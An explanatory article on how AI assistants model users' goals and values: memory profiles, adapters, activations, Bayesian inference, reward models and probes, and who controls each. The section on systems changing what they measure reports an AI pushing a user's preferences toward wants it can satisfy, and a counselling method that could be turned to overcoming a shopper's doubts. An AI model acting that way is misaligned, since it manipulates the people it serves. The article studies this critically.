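# How AI systems represent users' goals and values, and who controls the representation

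## What is a user model, and where is it kept?

A user model is a representation of a person that a computer system uses to predict or serve that person. Online shops and search engines have built user models for decades. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude now build them from conversations in which people describe their work, health and plans in their own words. The assistant then fits its answers to the person, which is called personalisation, so two people can type the same question and receive different replies. How much control a user has over the model depends partly on its form and where the system keeps it.

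In *User Modeling and User Profiling*, Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2024) compared more than two decades of definitions and concluded that "user model" and "user profile" had become synonyms. For AI assistants, it helps to separate the terms. "User model" can mean the representation in any form, including numbers that nobody writes down. "Stored profile" can mean the notes, summaries and indexed past chats that a service keeps between conversations, which companies market as "memory". Old chat logs become a user model only when a system uses them to decide how to treat someone.

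The idea dates from the late 1970s, when Perrault, Allen and Cohen studied how a program might work out a speaker's beliefs and goals from dialogue. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, described Grundy, a program that suggested novels as a librarian would. It asked new users for a few words about themselves and matched the words to stereotypes (bundles of traits such as "intellectual" or "sports person"). Twenty-three people tried it, and they liked the sound of 102 of the 141 books it chose with the user model, compared with 54 of 114 chosen at random. By the late 1990s online shops were tailoring offers to each customer's browsing and purchases. Most recommender systems of that time relied on the tastes of other users, but Mooney and Roy (2000), in *Content-Based Book Recommending Using Learning for Text Categorization*, used information about the books themselves. Much of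 the field moved to neural networks in the later 2010s. In February 2024 OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a first test of memory in its assistant, and in April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations. A background process known as "dreaming" picks out the useful parts, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, reported that by late 2026 Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was also taking notes on its users' preferences.

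### Goals, values, preferences and circumstances

Nadia, a fictional user, asks an assistant in one month for a gluten-free cake recipe for a friend, an explanation of how notice periods work in employment contracts, and help shortening her CV. She has a job, wants a different one and has not told her employer. She eats gluten without trouble.

A full model of Nadia would include her goals, values, preferences and circumstances. Her goal, or what she is trying to achieve, is to start a new job by the summer. One of her values, or what she holds important, is loyalty to her colleagues, so she does not want to leave them short-staffed. She prefers a one-page CV to a two-page one. Her circumstances, or the facts of her situation, include a contract that requires three months' notice.

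These kinds of content go out of date in different ways. The goal lapses when she signs a new contract. Her circumstances can change even if what she wants doesn't, for instance if her employer cuts the notice period. Her preference about length applies to CVs and may not apply to recipes. Her loyalty will probably outlast all of these, but she doesn't mention it in any of her three requests.

Existing schemes categorize information about users differently. Conrardy, Capozucca and Cabot (2025), in *Towards a Unified User Modeling Language for Engineering Human Centered AI Systems*, proposed a standard format with separate categories for goals, preferences, personality and personal information, in which a goal can have a deadline. The format has no category for values; the nearest entries are motivation and attitude, both under personality. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic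 Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. About half the entries described a state of mind, and 73% of those recorded a "desire", a category that combines preferences, wishes, aspirations and goals. The figure therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT stored a passing aim rather than a settled taste.

### Supplied, observed and inferred data

The content of a user model can also be sorted by source. Nadia supplies some of it, for example by typing that the cake is for a friend. The system observes some of it, such as the time she writes and the device she uses. The rest is inferred data, meaning conclusions the system draws from what she supplied and what it observed.

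A real profile mixes all of these. In June 2025 Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* reproduced parts of a summary that the programmer Simon Willison had got from ChatGPT with a carefully worded prompt. The summary included the name on his account, his phone's operating system and his average message length. It also described him as "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans", based on conversations that included pelican jokes and fictional pelicans. One line classed 25% of his recent messages as "good interaction quality". That figure belongs with the inferences, because some process had to judge what counts as good.

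Rich gave two reasons for a system to infer a user's traits instead of asking about them: a useful model would take too many questions, and people describe themselves unreliably. But inferences can also be wrong, as her own program, Grundy, shows. A user named John Greene described himself with a list of words that included "jewish". From that word Grundy inferred that he was politically liberal and interested in the relationship of man to God, and it offered him a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. He turned it down. Grundy then asked about the possible reasons one at a time until it reached the religious theme, and corrected the entry.

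Grundy could trace the mistake because it stored a confidence rating and a list of reasons with every belief about a user. Some of the entries that Dash and colleagues quote contain much less information. When one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", a plausible guess worded as a fact.

Nadia's three requests leave room for the same kind of slip.

| What Nadia asked for | What a system might rightly conclude | What it might wrongly conclude |
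|---|---|---|
| A gluten-free cake for a friend | She has a friend who avoids gluten | She has coeliac disease |
| How notice periods work | She may be thinking of resigning | She has lost her job, or she manages staff and wants to dismiss someone |
| A shorter CV | She is applying for jobs | She is unemployed |

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes a similar case with the error reversed. A user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the memory system infers that the user no longer has the allergy. In both cases, the system attributes a fact about the friend to the user, and the saved note then affects later recommendations without anyone noticing.

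A manager or a law student could just as easily have asked Nadia's question about notice periods. Combined with her CV, the question most likely means that she plans to resign, although she never mentioned it. That conclusion is correct, and it is the one she would least like her employer to read. The false entry about coeliac disease carries a different risk because it concerns her health, and European law includes health data in the special categories that need stricter protection.

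### Three places where a user model can sit

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a modern assistant, is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers set during training. When Nadia sends a message, the network processes the text layer by layer and computes a new set of numbers, called activations, at each layer. Some activations encode assumptions about her, such as her age, knowledge and goals, and these form the implicit user model. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) stress that such a representation captures who the model takes the user to be, which may differ from who the user is. The system does not write these assumptions down, so when the next message arrives, the network infers them again from the text it is given.

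The stored profile is kept outside the network, in the application around it. Software picks details out of a conversation and saves them. If Nadia asks for dinner ideas in the spring, the software searches the saved details for relevant ones and adds them to the text that the network reads before replying. Loomba and Leong describe the effect as the model "being handed its notes again and again". Conrardy and colleagues built a simple version, in which a web application pastes a structured file about the user into the instructions. When asked for muscle-building exercises, the assistant suggested seated ones if the file described a paraplegic man of 30, and light resistance training if it described a man of 80. Some stored profiles can't be read this way because the system compresses a person's behaviour into a string of numbers. Sampson and Bogen (2025) point out in *It’s (Getting) Personal*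 that it can be hard to tell which characteristics such a string captures.

The two places are connected because the network computes its activations from all the text it is given, including any stored note, such as "Nadia has coeliac disease". If the note is wrong, the reply will be based on the same mistake.

Training can also store a user model in a network's weights. The usual method trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one person, and leaves the shared network unchanged. *User as Engram* (2026) explains that saved notes take up space in the prompt for every question, while an adapter takes up none but alters every computation the network performs for that user.

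Which works better appears to depend on the task. Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, trained a second network to read a person's past interactions and produce an adapter in a single step. With these adapters, the base model averaged 74% accuracy on benchmark classification tasks, compared with 63% when it had the person's full history in its input instead. The two methods performed almost equally well on writing tasks. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, found a weakness in adapters that matters more to someone in Nadia's position. He asked about things that fifty synthetic users had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. A system that searched saved text correctly answered 99% of the time that the subject had not come up. Per-user adapters did so 9% of the time, or 53% when they received the same instruction to admit that a subject was absent. Otherwise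 they tended to invent an answer. The adapters imitated personal writing style better on one small model, but that advantage nearly disappeared on another.

### Why chatting does not normally change the weights

An assistant almost never learns from users as they type, though many people assume it does. Training compares a network's output with a target and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. When the assistant replies to Nadia, it only reads the weights, so the conversation leaves them unchanged.

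Companies have practical reasons to keep it that way. One set of weights serves many people, so an adjustment made for Nadia would change other people's answers too. Giving everyone an adapter avoids this, but Xie and colleagues note that the conventional method requires separate training and storage for each person, and retraining whenever that person's preferences change. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) discusses how training on a narrow body of text can also damage a model's general abilities, including its ability to follow instructions. According to Sampson and Bogen, companies that retrain models for customers mostly do so for a field of work or a group of users.

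There are two exceptions. First, a company can collect conversations and train a later model on them. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts this way unless the user switches the setting off. This training aims to improve the model for everybody, not to represent Nadia. Second, some firms now sell weights trained for one customer. The startup Engram launched in June 2026 with $98 million and partners including Microsoft (Quartz, 2026). According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, it trains existing models on a customer's own information and, in its work with the legal AI company Harvey, combines the result with notes and document search. These customers are organisations, but the lower costs that *WASP* aims for could make such training affordable for individuals.

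### Four powers over a user model

Control of a user model consists of at least four powers: to make it, to see it, to use it, and to move or destroy it. A different party can hold each power, so saying that someone "controls" the model is vague.

Whoever makes a user model decides what goes into it. Dash and colleagues searched users' messages for words such as "remember" and "store" and found an explicit request behind only 4% of the saved ChatGPT memories. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. A keyword search will miss some unusually worded requests, but hardly enough to change the finding that ChatGPT started most of the memories itself. Users still influenced the memories through what they chose to talk about.

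A user who can add to a profile may still be unable to see all of it. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of five assistants, found that without special prompting, the memory pages of ChatGPT, Claude and Replika displayed only part of what the assistants held, and Gemini and Copilot displayed nothing. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT's memory summary may leave details out.

Use of a user model includes personalising replies and anything else the holder does with it, such as training. A ChatGPT user can select "Don't mention this again" for a remembered fact, which restricts one use of the fact but leaves its original source in place. Turning memory off does not stop ChatGPT from making limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

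Deleting a user model can take several steps because copies are stored in different places. If Nadia deletes the chat about the cake, a memory saved from that chat can remain, and she has to delete it separately. To move her model to another service, she needs portability, the ability to take her data out in a form the other service can use.

Where a representation is kept affects which of these powers an ordinary user could exercise. A company can show Nadia a written note and let her correct a line or copy the note elsewhere. It could delete her adapter, which is a file, but it could not easily show her where the adapter records that she has coeliac disease, because an adapter doesn't store facts as sentences. The implicit user model is gone before she could ask about it, and reading it requires access to the network's internal numbers.

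The same distinctions separate two claims that people often confuse. "The company models me" describes what software does, and it is true of Nadia as soon as an assistant adjusts a reply to its picture of her. "The company owns the model of me" means that the company has the right to exercise these powers as it likes and to shut Nadia out of them, which does not follow from the first claim. Rich compared her program to a small-town librarian who knows every reader and can recommend a book at once. Such a librarian models her readers, but few people would say that she owns anything of theirs. In the prototype that Conrardy and colleagues built, the user uploads the profile. Nadia could write such a file herself, leave out the job search, and let an assistant use it for an afternoon. The company would then be modelling her from a document that belongs to her, and if it kept no copy, she could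 take the file to a competitor the next day.

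## How can a system work out what a person wants and values?

Nadia never told the assistant that she was looking for a job. To reach that conclusion, a system has to start from what she did and work back to a goal that would explain it. The standard method is Bayesian updating. The system lists the goals a person might have, gives each one a probability, and revises the probabilities whenever the person acts:

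P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the system sees the action. P(action | goal) is the likelihood, the probability of the action if the person had that goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The system multiplies the two numbers for each goal, then scales the results so they add up to 100%.

### Whose job search is it?

Suppose the system considers three explanations for the questions on Nadia's account: she is job hunting, her partner is job hunting and borrows her account, or neither is job hunting. The figures below are invented, but a real system would do the same arithmetic.

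| | Nadia is job hunting | Her partner is, on her account | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Likelihood of the notice-period question | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood of the CV question | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| The three numbers multiplied | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.00105 |
| Probability after both questions | 65% | 32% | 3% |

The notice-period question alone raises the probability that Nadia is job hunting from 20% to 54%, and the CV question raises it to 65%. "Neither" starts as the favourite and falls to 3%, because a household with no job search would rarely produce both questions. (Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, once the goal is fixed, asking one question doesn't make the other more or less likely.)

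More questions about references or interviews will never show which of the two is job hunting, because Nadia and her partner would be equally likely to ask them. Nadia started out twice as probable as her partner, and each question leaves that ratio unchanged, so after a hundred questions the system would still be at 67% and 33%. It needs evidence that one person is more likely to produce than the other. If the CV names an employer that Nadia has mentioned in other chats, a match that is nine times as likely if the CV is hers, the odds rise from 2:1 to 18:1, which gives Nadia a probability of about 95%.

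A system can also reach 95% by mistake. If its designers never thought of a second person on the account and counted the partner's 0.1 under "neither", the same two questions would raise Nadia from 20% to 95%. With no better evidence, the system would be more confident only because the best rival explanation is missing from its list.

### The noisy-choice model

Somebody has to supply the likelihoods. In machine learning they usually come from a noisy-choice model, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality. It gives each option a utility, a number for how good the option is for the person. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the probability of a choice is then proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. Applied to goals, this becomes:

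P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × utility of the action for that goal)

The number β stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. Say a one-page CV is worth one unit more to Nadia than a two-page one. If β is 0, she chooses at random and picks the one-page version half the time. If β is 1, she picks it 73% of the time, and if β is 3, she picks it 95% of the time. If β is very large, she picks it almost every time.

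The model lets a system learn from people who make mistakes. If Nadia once chooses the two-page CV, the system only slightly lowers its confidence in its estimate of her preference. Researchers have extended the formula from people's actions to their direct comparisons between options and to what they say.

A model that treats people's mistakes as random works less well when those mistakes follow a pattern. If someone means to be asleep by eleven but watches videos until one every night, the model will infer that they prefer to stay up late.

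The formula is also ambiguous, because β and utility appear only as a product. It predicts the same choices for a careful person with a mild preference (a β of 3 and a utility difference of 1) as for a careless person with a strong one (a β of 1 and a difference of 3). It also predicts those choices for a person with a β of −1 who prefers the two-page CV by three units, and so reliably picks the version she likes less.

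### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation can rule out that last person, absurd as she sounds. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, there is some planner that connects that behaviour to any given set of wants.

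At least three explanations fit everything Nadia could ever do:

- She wants nothing, and acts by a fixed rule.
- She wants exactly what she does at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and always makes the worst choice.

Scientists would normally discard such explanations by preferring the simplest theory that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. The three absurd explanations were among the simplest, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account of Nadia would have to specify every bias she has and how strong it is. Reversing both the wants and the planner in any sensible account also produces an explanation that is about as simple as the original.

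The proofs in this argument assume an ordinary programming language, since someone could contrive one in which the sensible account is very short. The claim that sensible accounts are more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by noting that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person when the order of questions changes. The result doesn't depend much on this conjecture, because if the sensible account were as simple as the absurd ones, Occam's razor would still give no reason to prefer it.

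Their poker example shows how this could happen with ordinary motives. Alice holds a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. In this hand the two motives are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call.

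In everyday life, an onlooker would watch Alice play a few more hands and soon form a view. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the onlooker already relies on normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These beliefs can't come from observation alone. People must share many of them, because they often agree about who is acting irrationally.

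So a system can infer what someone wants only if its designers build in assumptions of this kind. The mildest is that β is positive, meaning that people choose what is better for them more often than not, which rules out Nadia's mirror image. Designers can also list known biases, such as short-sightedness, and infer those along with the preferences, but a bias missing from the list will still distort the result.

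Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people make good use of limited time and attention, an assumption called resource rationality. If Nadia starts a job application and misses the deadline, a system that accounts for her busy week can still conclude that she wanted to apply. It would also give more weight to decisions she had thought about longer. They suggest this may avoid the problem of wants that cannot be identified from any observation. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely hard to put into practice. They also objected that explaining biases as good solutions for an ancestral environment assumes that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals. Resource rationality looks useful for working out everyday goals, but nobody has shown that it solves the general problem.

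A system can ask a person what she wants, but her answer is one more piece of behaviour to interpret. Believing it requires assuming that she is sincere and knows her own mind. That assumption is small when the system asks whether she is looking for a job, but larger when it asks how much loyalty to her colleagues matters to her.

### Clicks, stated wishes and considered values

Commercial systems mostly assume, much more crudely, that people want whatever they click on, watch or reply to. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences". In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform that assumes this to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has nearly finished. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

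Their mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. After each post or video, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one regardless. Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested, and W the value of whatever else the person could be doing. If the person visits at all, then:

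- expected number of items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The second term in each line represents the time after the reflective self wants to stop. This extra time makes the session longer and leaves the person worse off.

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. If nothing on the platform hooks the impulsive self (p = 0), the person views five items on average and gains five units. If p rises to 0.8, the person views nine items but gains only one unit. If the platform instead improves its content until q is 8/9, the person also views nine items but gains nine units. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell these two changes apart. If it keeps making its content more compulsive, visits lengthen until p reaches 5/6, where the benefit is zero. Beyond that point, the person quits.

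Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform sincerely wants to help its users, so the harm in their model comes entirely from the platform misunderstanding them. They don't claim that compulsive content is always harmful, since people may also value it on reflection. Their model is theoretical and doesn't measure how often real platforms make this mistake.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then asked about each tweet whether the person wanted to see more like it.

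Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the recent ones. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, this ranking had made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore weak evidence of what people said they wanted, and for political tweets it was misleading.

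Stated preferences have problems too. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by stated preference, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. They had only about twenty tweets per person, so a full-scale version might behave differently. Even so, someone who values hearing from opponents can say no to every tweet an opponent writes.

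A more recent experiment, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values directly. It compared each person's ranking of 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, with the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values at 0.30. Among these posts, the ones the algorithm promoted ran against their values, at −0.15. When the study was repeated, the score for promoted posts was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

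Epstein and colleagues found that the posts people liked or reposted tended to match their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats tended slightly to go against their values. These findings come from only 149 people. The researchers suggest that people may reply in order to argue, but they present this as a hypothesis for others to test. X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so it treats an argument as strong evidence of interest.

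Even a perfect record of people's preferences would not be enough for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. A preference only ranks one option above another, and people construct these rankings from their values and reasons. Suppose Nadia would rather leave her job in June than in April, because a replacement starts in May and she doesn't want to leave her colleagues short-staffed. The ranking doesn't include that reason. If the replacement arrives early, her preference reverses although her loyalty hasn't changed, and a system with a record of her reason could predict the reversal.

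One proposal models a decision in three steps. The person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as loyalty and income, then weighs the standards against each other where possible, and then decides. Weighing may not always be possible, since Nadia may have no settled view of how much salary her loyalty is worth. A utility function always includes an exchange rate between the standards, even if the person has none. Experiments have found such gaps in some people's preferences.

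This is a good argument against treating preferences as the whole of what someone values, but a weaker one against using them at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are usefully compact, and that learning them can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. Their alternative is still a proposal. They also doubt that decisions alone contain enough information to recover someone's values, and suggest using what language models have learned about the meaning of words such as "helpful".

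### A vector for each user

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats this criticism and adds a practical complaint that the usual training methods treat people's preferences as if they were all alike and never changed. Personalised reward models address the assumption that preferences are all alike.

A reward model is a network that scores possible replies. Developers use the scores to train an assistant, or to pick the best of several drafts. They train the network on people's comparisons of pairs of replies, and normally assume that a person prefers reply A to reply B with probability σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. This is the noisy-choice model with two options and β set to 1.

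If everyone shares one reward model, opposite tastes cancel out. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal replies and another who prefers casual ones. The shared model scores both styles about equally, so it satisfies neither person.

The remedy in several recent systems is to divide the work. A shared network rates each reply on a number of dimensions, and each user has a list of weights, or vector, for how much each dimension matters to them. The user's score for a reply is the weighted sum:

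score for user u = w₁ × dimension 1 + w₂ × dimension 2 + …

Suppose there are two dimensions, brevity and formality. Nadia's weights are 2 and 1. Omar, another fictional user, has weights of 1 and 3. Reply A is brief and casual, and reply B is long and formal.

| | Score for reply A | Score for reply B | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Omar | 1 | 3 | 12% |

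*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) learns the dimensions from a dataset in which several people judge the same pairs of replies. In *LoRe* (2025), the dimensions stay fixed for a new user. The system learns only that person's weights, by finding the ones that make their choices in a handful of comparisons most probable. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) points out that this step needs much less computing power than training the shared network, so it can happen locally. A person's weights could then, in principle, stay on their own device.

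Such a small user model can express only what the shared dimensions cover, so if Nadia cares about something outside them, no choice of weights will represent it. In practice, the dimensions also don't come with names like "brevity". *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tries to make them easier to study by separating what users have in common from what divides them. Because the score is a weighted sum, enough of one quality can always make up for a lack of another, which is the assumption that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject. A vector of this kind is a reasonable record of how Nadia likes her answers written, but it would be a poor way to represent her loyalty to her colleagues.

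### When the system changes what it measures

The methods above treat a person's wants as fixed while the system observes them. But a system that acts on its user model also affects the person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and concludes that these people really like the products.

They also show why a system that tries to satisfy people might do this without anyone intending it. Suppose the system can either leave Nadia's tastes alone, which is worth 0.50 to her as she is now, or push her towards new wants that it can satisfy completely. The push is worth 0.48 by her present wants and 1 by the new ones. If the system assigns a 10% chance to the new wants counting as her real preferences, the expected value of the push is 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.53. This is higher than 0.50, so the system chooses the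 push.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides someone's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves those preferences badly. This definition covers manipulative advertising, but it is too broad, because it also covers failing to help someone become perfectly rational. A usable rule would need some idea of a person's right to make up their own mind, which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge is not yet part of their mathematics.

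Evidence that real systems change people's preferences is mixed. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people on X may be caught in a loop in which they reply to posts they dislike, the algorithm shows them more, and they reply again. That loop would change people's behaviour without necessarily changing what they value. Milli and colleagues found that reading tweets the algorithm selected made people feel worse about their political opponents. But they asked immediately after each tweet, and they cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on such feelings over up to three months.

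Some newer assistants aim to change the user's state of mind. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one called PUMA, built for health counselling. In the paper's example, a patient says, "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks". The patient may be worried about side effects, pleased with their progress or thinking of stopping, and each possibility calls for a different reply.

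PUMA keeps a running estimate of hidden states such as these. At every turn it predicts how its last reply will have changed the patient's state, then uses Bayesian updating to correct the prediction based on what the patient says next. It favours responses that are likely to reduce its uncertainty about the patient and bring the conversation closer to outcomes set in advance as desirable. In tests on counselling conversations, it did better than ordinary language models over long exchanges.

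A counsellor is supposed to change how a patient thinks about treatment, so this seems a fair use of the method. But the designer chooses which outcomes count as desirable. A shop could use the same method with a purchase as the desired outcome, and the system would then estimate Nadia's doubts in order to overcome them.

### How well do language models infer unstated circumstances?

In Nadia's example, somebody had to fill in the table of likelihoods by hand. Language models are trained on so much text about who asks what, and why, that they can make similar inferences without such a table. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer sensitive personal attributes from what people write.

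In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) let people check such inferences about themselves. They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and processed up to 100 of each person's most recent conversations. A small language model extracted facts from the person's messages, and a stronger one then drew conclusions that went beyond those facts. For example, it might infer a salary of $180,000 to $250,000 from "Works as a software engineer at Google".

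The inferences fell into six categories: identity, psychological traits (including values), interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Each participant picked one inference from every category, and the software added the one it rated most sensitive from the rest of that category. Each person therefore received twelve inferences, except one who received eleven, for a total of 215. Participants rated 77.2% of them as accurate, 7.0% as neutral and the rest, about one in six, as wrong.

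Nadia would recognize the mistakes. The software treated a detail from a job description that one participant had pasted in as a fact about that participant. It treated another person's single request as a habit. In other cases, it attributed to participants things that someone else had typed on a shared account.

The inferences behind the 77% figure are not a random sample, because participants chose half of them for standing out and the software chose the other half for their sensitivity. The figure also combines all six categories, and a person's job is easier to check than their values. Some inferences may have been hard to get wrong. Monteiro and colleagues illustrate their method with "May feel work pressure while sick", which is true of many people. The researchers also built their own software for the study, so the result shows what a company could infer from someone's chats, which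 may differ from what ChatGPT does infer.

A stricter test is whether a description of someone predicts what they do. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026), a small language model read a conversation and described the user's task and behavior. A second model then played that user in a new conversation with an assistant, and a judge compared the imitation with the original. Over 700 conversations, the imitations scored an average of 3.41 out of 10. When other models pointed out what each description had missed, the average rose to 4.93 after one revision and 6.10 after ten.

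The low starting score suggests that a description can sound right and still leave out much of what makes a person's behaviour distinctive. But the test covers how people phrase requests and respond to answers, not their circumstances or values. Even a score of 10 would only mean that the description reproduced the person's behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer could do perfectly without being able to tell what the person wanted.

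## What does a language model assume about its user while it answers?

When Nadia asks how notice periods work and the assistant explains how to resign, it is assuming she is an employee, not a manager. That assumption is part of the implicit user model. Researchers can now read and change some such assumptions, though mostly in small models whose weights anyone can download.

### Probes and steering

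For every word or part of a word, each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, computes 4,096 activations. No single activation stands for "this user is an employee", but a weighted sum of them may come close. A linear probe is such a sum. To build one, researchers collect conversations in which they know the user's trait, record the activations, and look for weights that make the sum high when the trait is present and low when it is absent:

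score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

Each h is an activation, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. The S-shaped curve that reward models use then turns the score into a probability, so a score of 2 becomes 88%.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. Steering tests whether the information matters. Researchers take the average activations from managers' conversations and subtract the average from employees' conversations, which gives a direction, d. They add a multiple of d to the activations while the network processes a new message:

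new activations = h + α × d

The number α sets the strength of the push. If the push changes the reply to the same question from Nadia from advice about resigning to advice about dismissal, the direction influences the reply. A hard enough push in any direction can disturb an answer, so careful researchers also test random directions for comparison.

### The 2024 dashboard

In 2024 a team led from Harvard combined the two techniques in TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard that showed users the model's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model, produced the estimates. Users could change them, and the software steered the network to match. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dashboard improved transparency and user experience. Of the eleven interfaces it compares,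 only TalkTuner shows ordinary users what a model assumes about them. *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), by TalkTuner's builders, reports that these representations of users affected the output of every model tested.

Small details of wording can change the estimates. *What gives you away*, a forum post, describes a replication of the dashboard's probes on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It compares 520 pairs of messages that differ in a single feature. Adding one emoji changed the gender estimate in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. More complex grammar tended to raise the education estimate, while switching from American to British spelling had almost no effect.

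The gender probe also had a strong default. For a neutral question, it gave a 94% probability that the user was male, or odds of about 16 to 1. "As a dad of three" multiplied those odds by about 16, raising the probability to 99.6%. "As a mum of three" divided them by about 16, which lowered the probability only to 50%. In Bayesian terms, the probe combined a strong prior with a weak response to "mum", which most people would treat as nearly conclusive. "My husband and I" gave a 97% probability of male, perhaps because the probe responded to the word "husband" rather than to the person using it.

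### What a user says and what the model infers

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether models assume more about users than they say about themselves. They scripted 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some neutral and some matching a stereotype of a particular group.

When users gave no background but mentioned stereotypically Asian items, a probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B classed them as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral items. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 0% to 24.6%. When users stated a fact about themselves, such errors became less common but did not disappear. Stereotypes about another gender still led the Llama probe to misidentify users' stated gender up to 38.6% of the time.

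Asking the models directly would rarely have revealed these assumptions, since they named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time in reply to questions such as "What is my race?" But when the simulated user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

It is harder to show that a model has inferred an identity at all. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave models conversations with cultural or age-related cues, along with matched neutral ones, and asked for five film recommendations. The further the cues moved a model's activations, the more its recommendations tended to change, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Removing the activation direction associated with a cue usually reduced the cue's influence more than telling the model to ignore demographics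 did. On one model, that instruction sometimes increased the influence.

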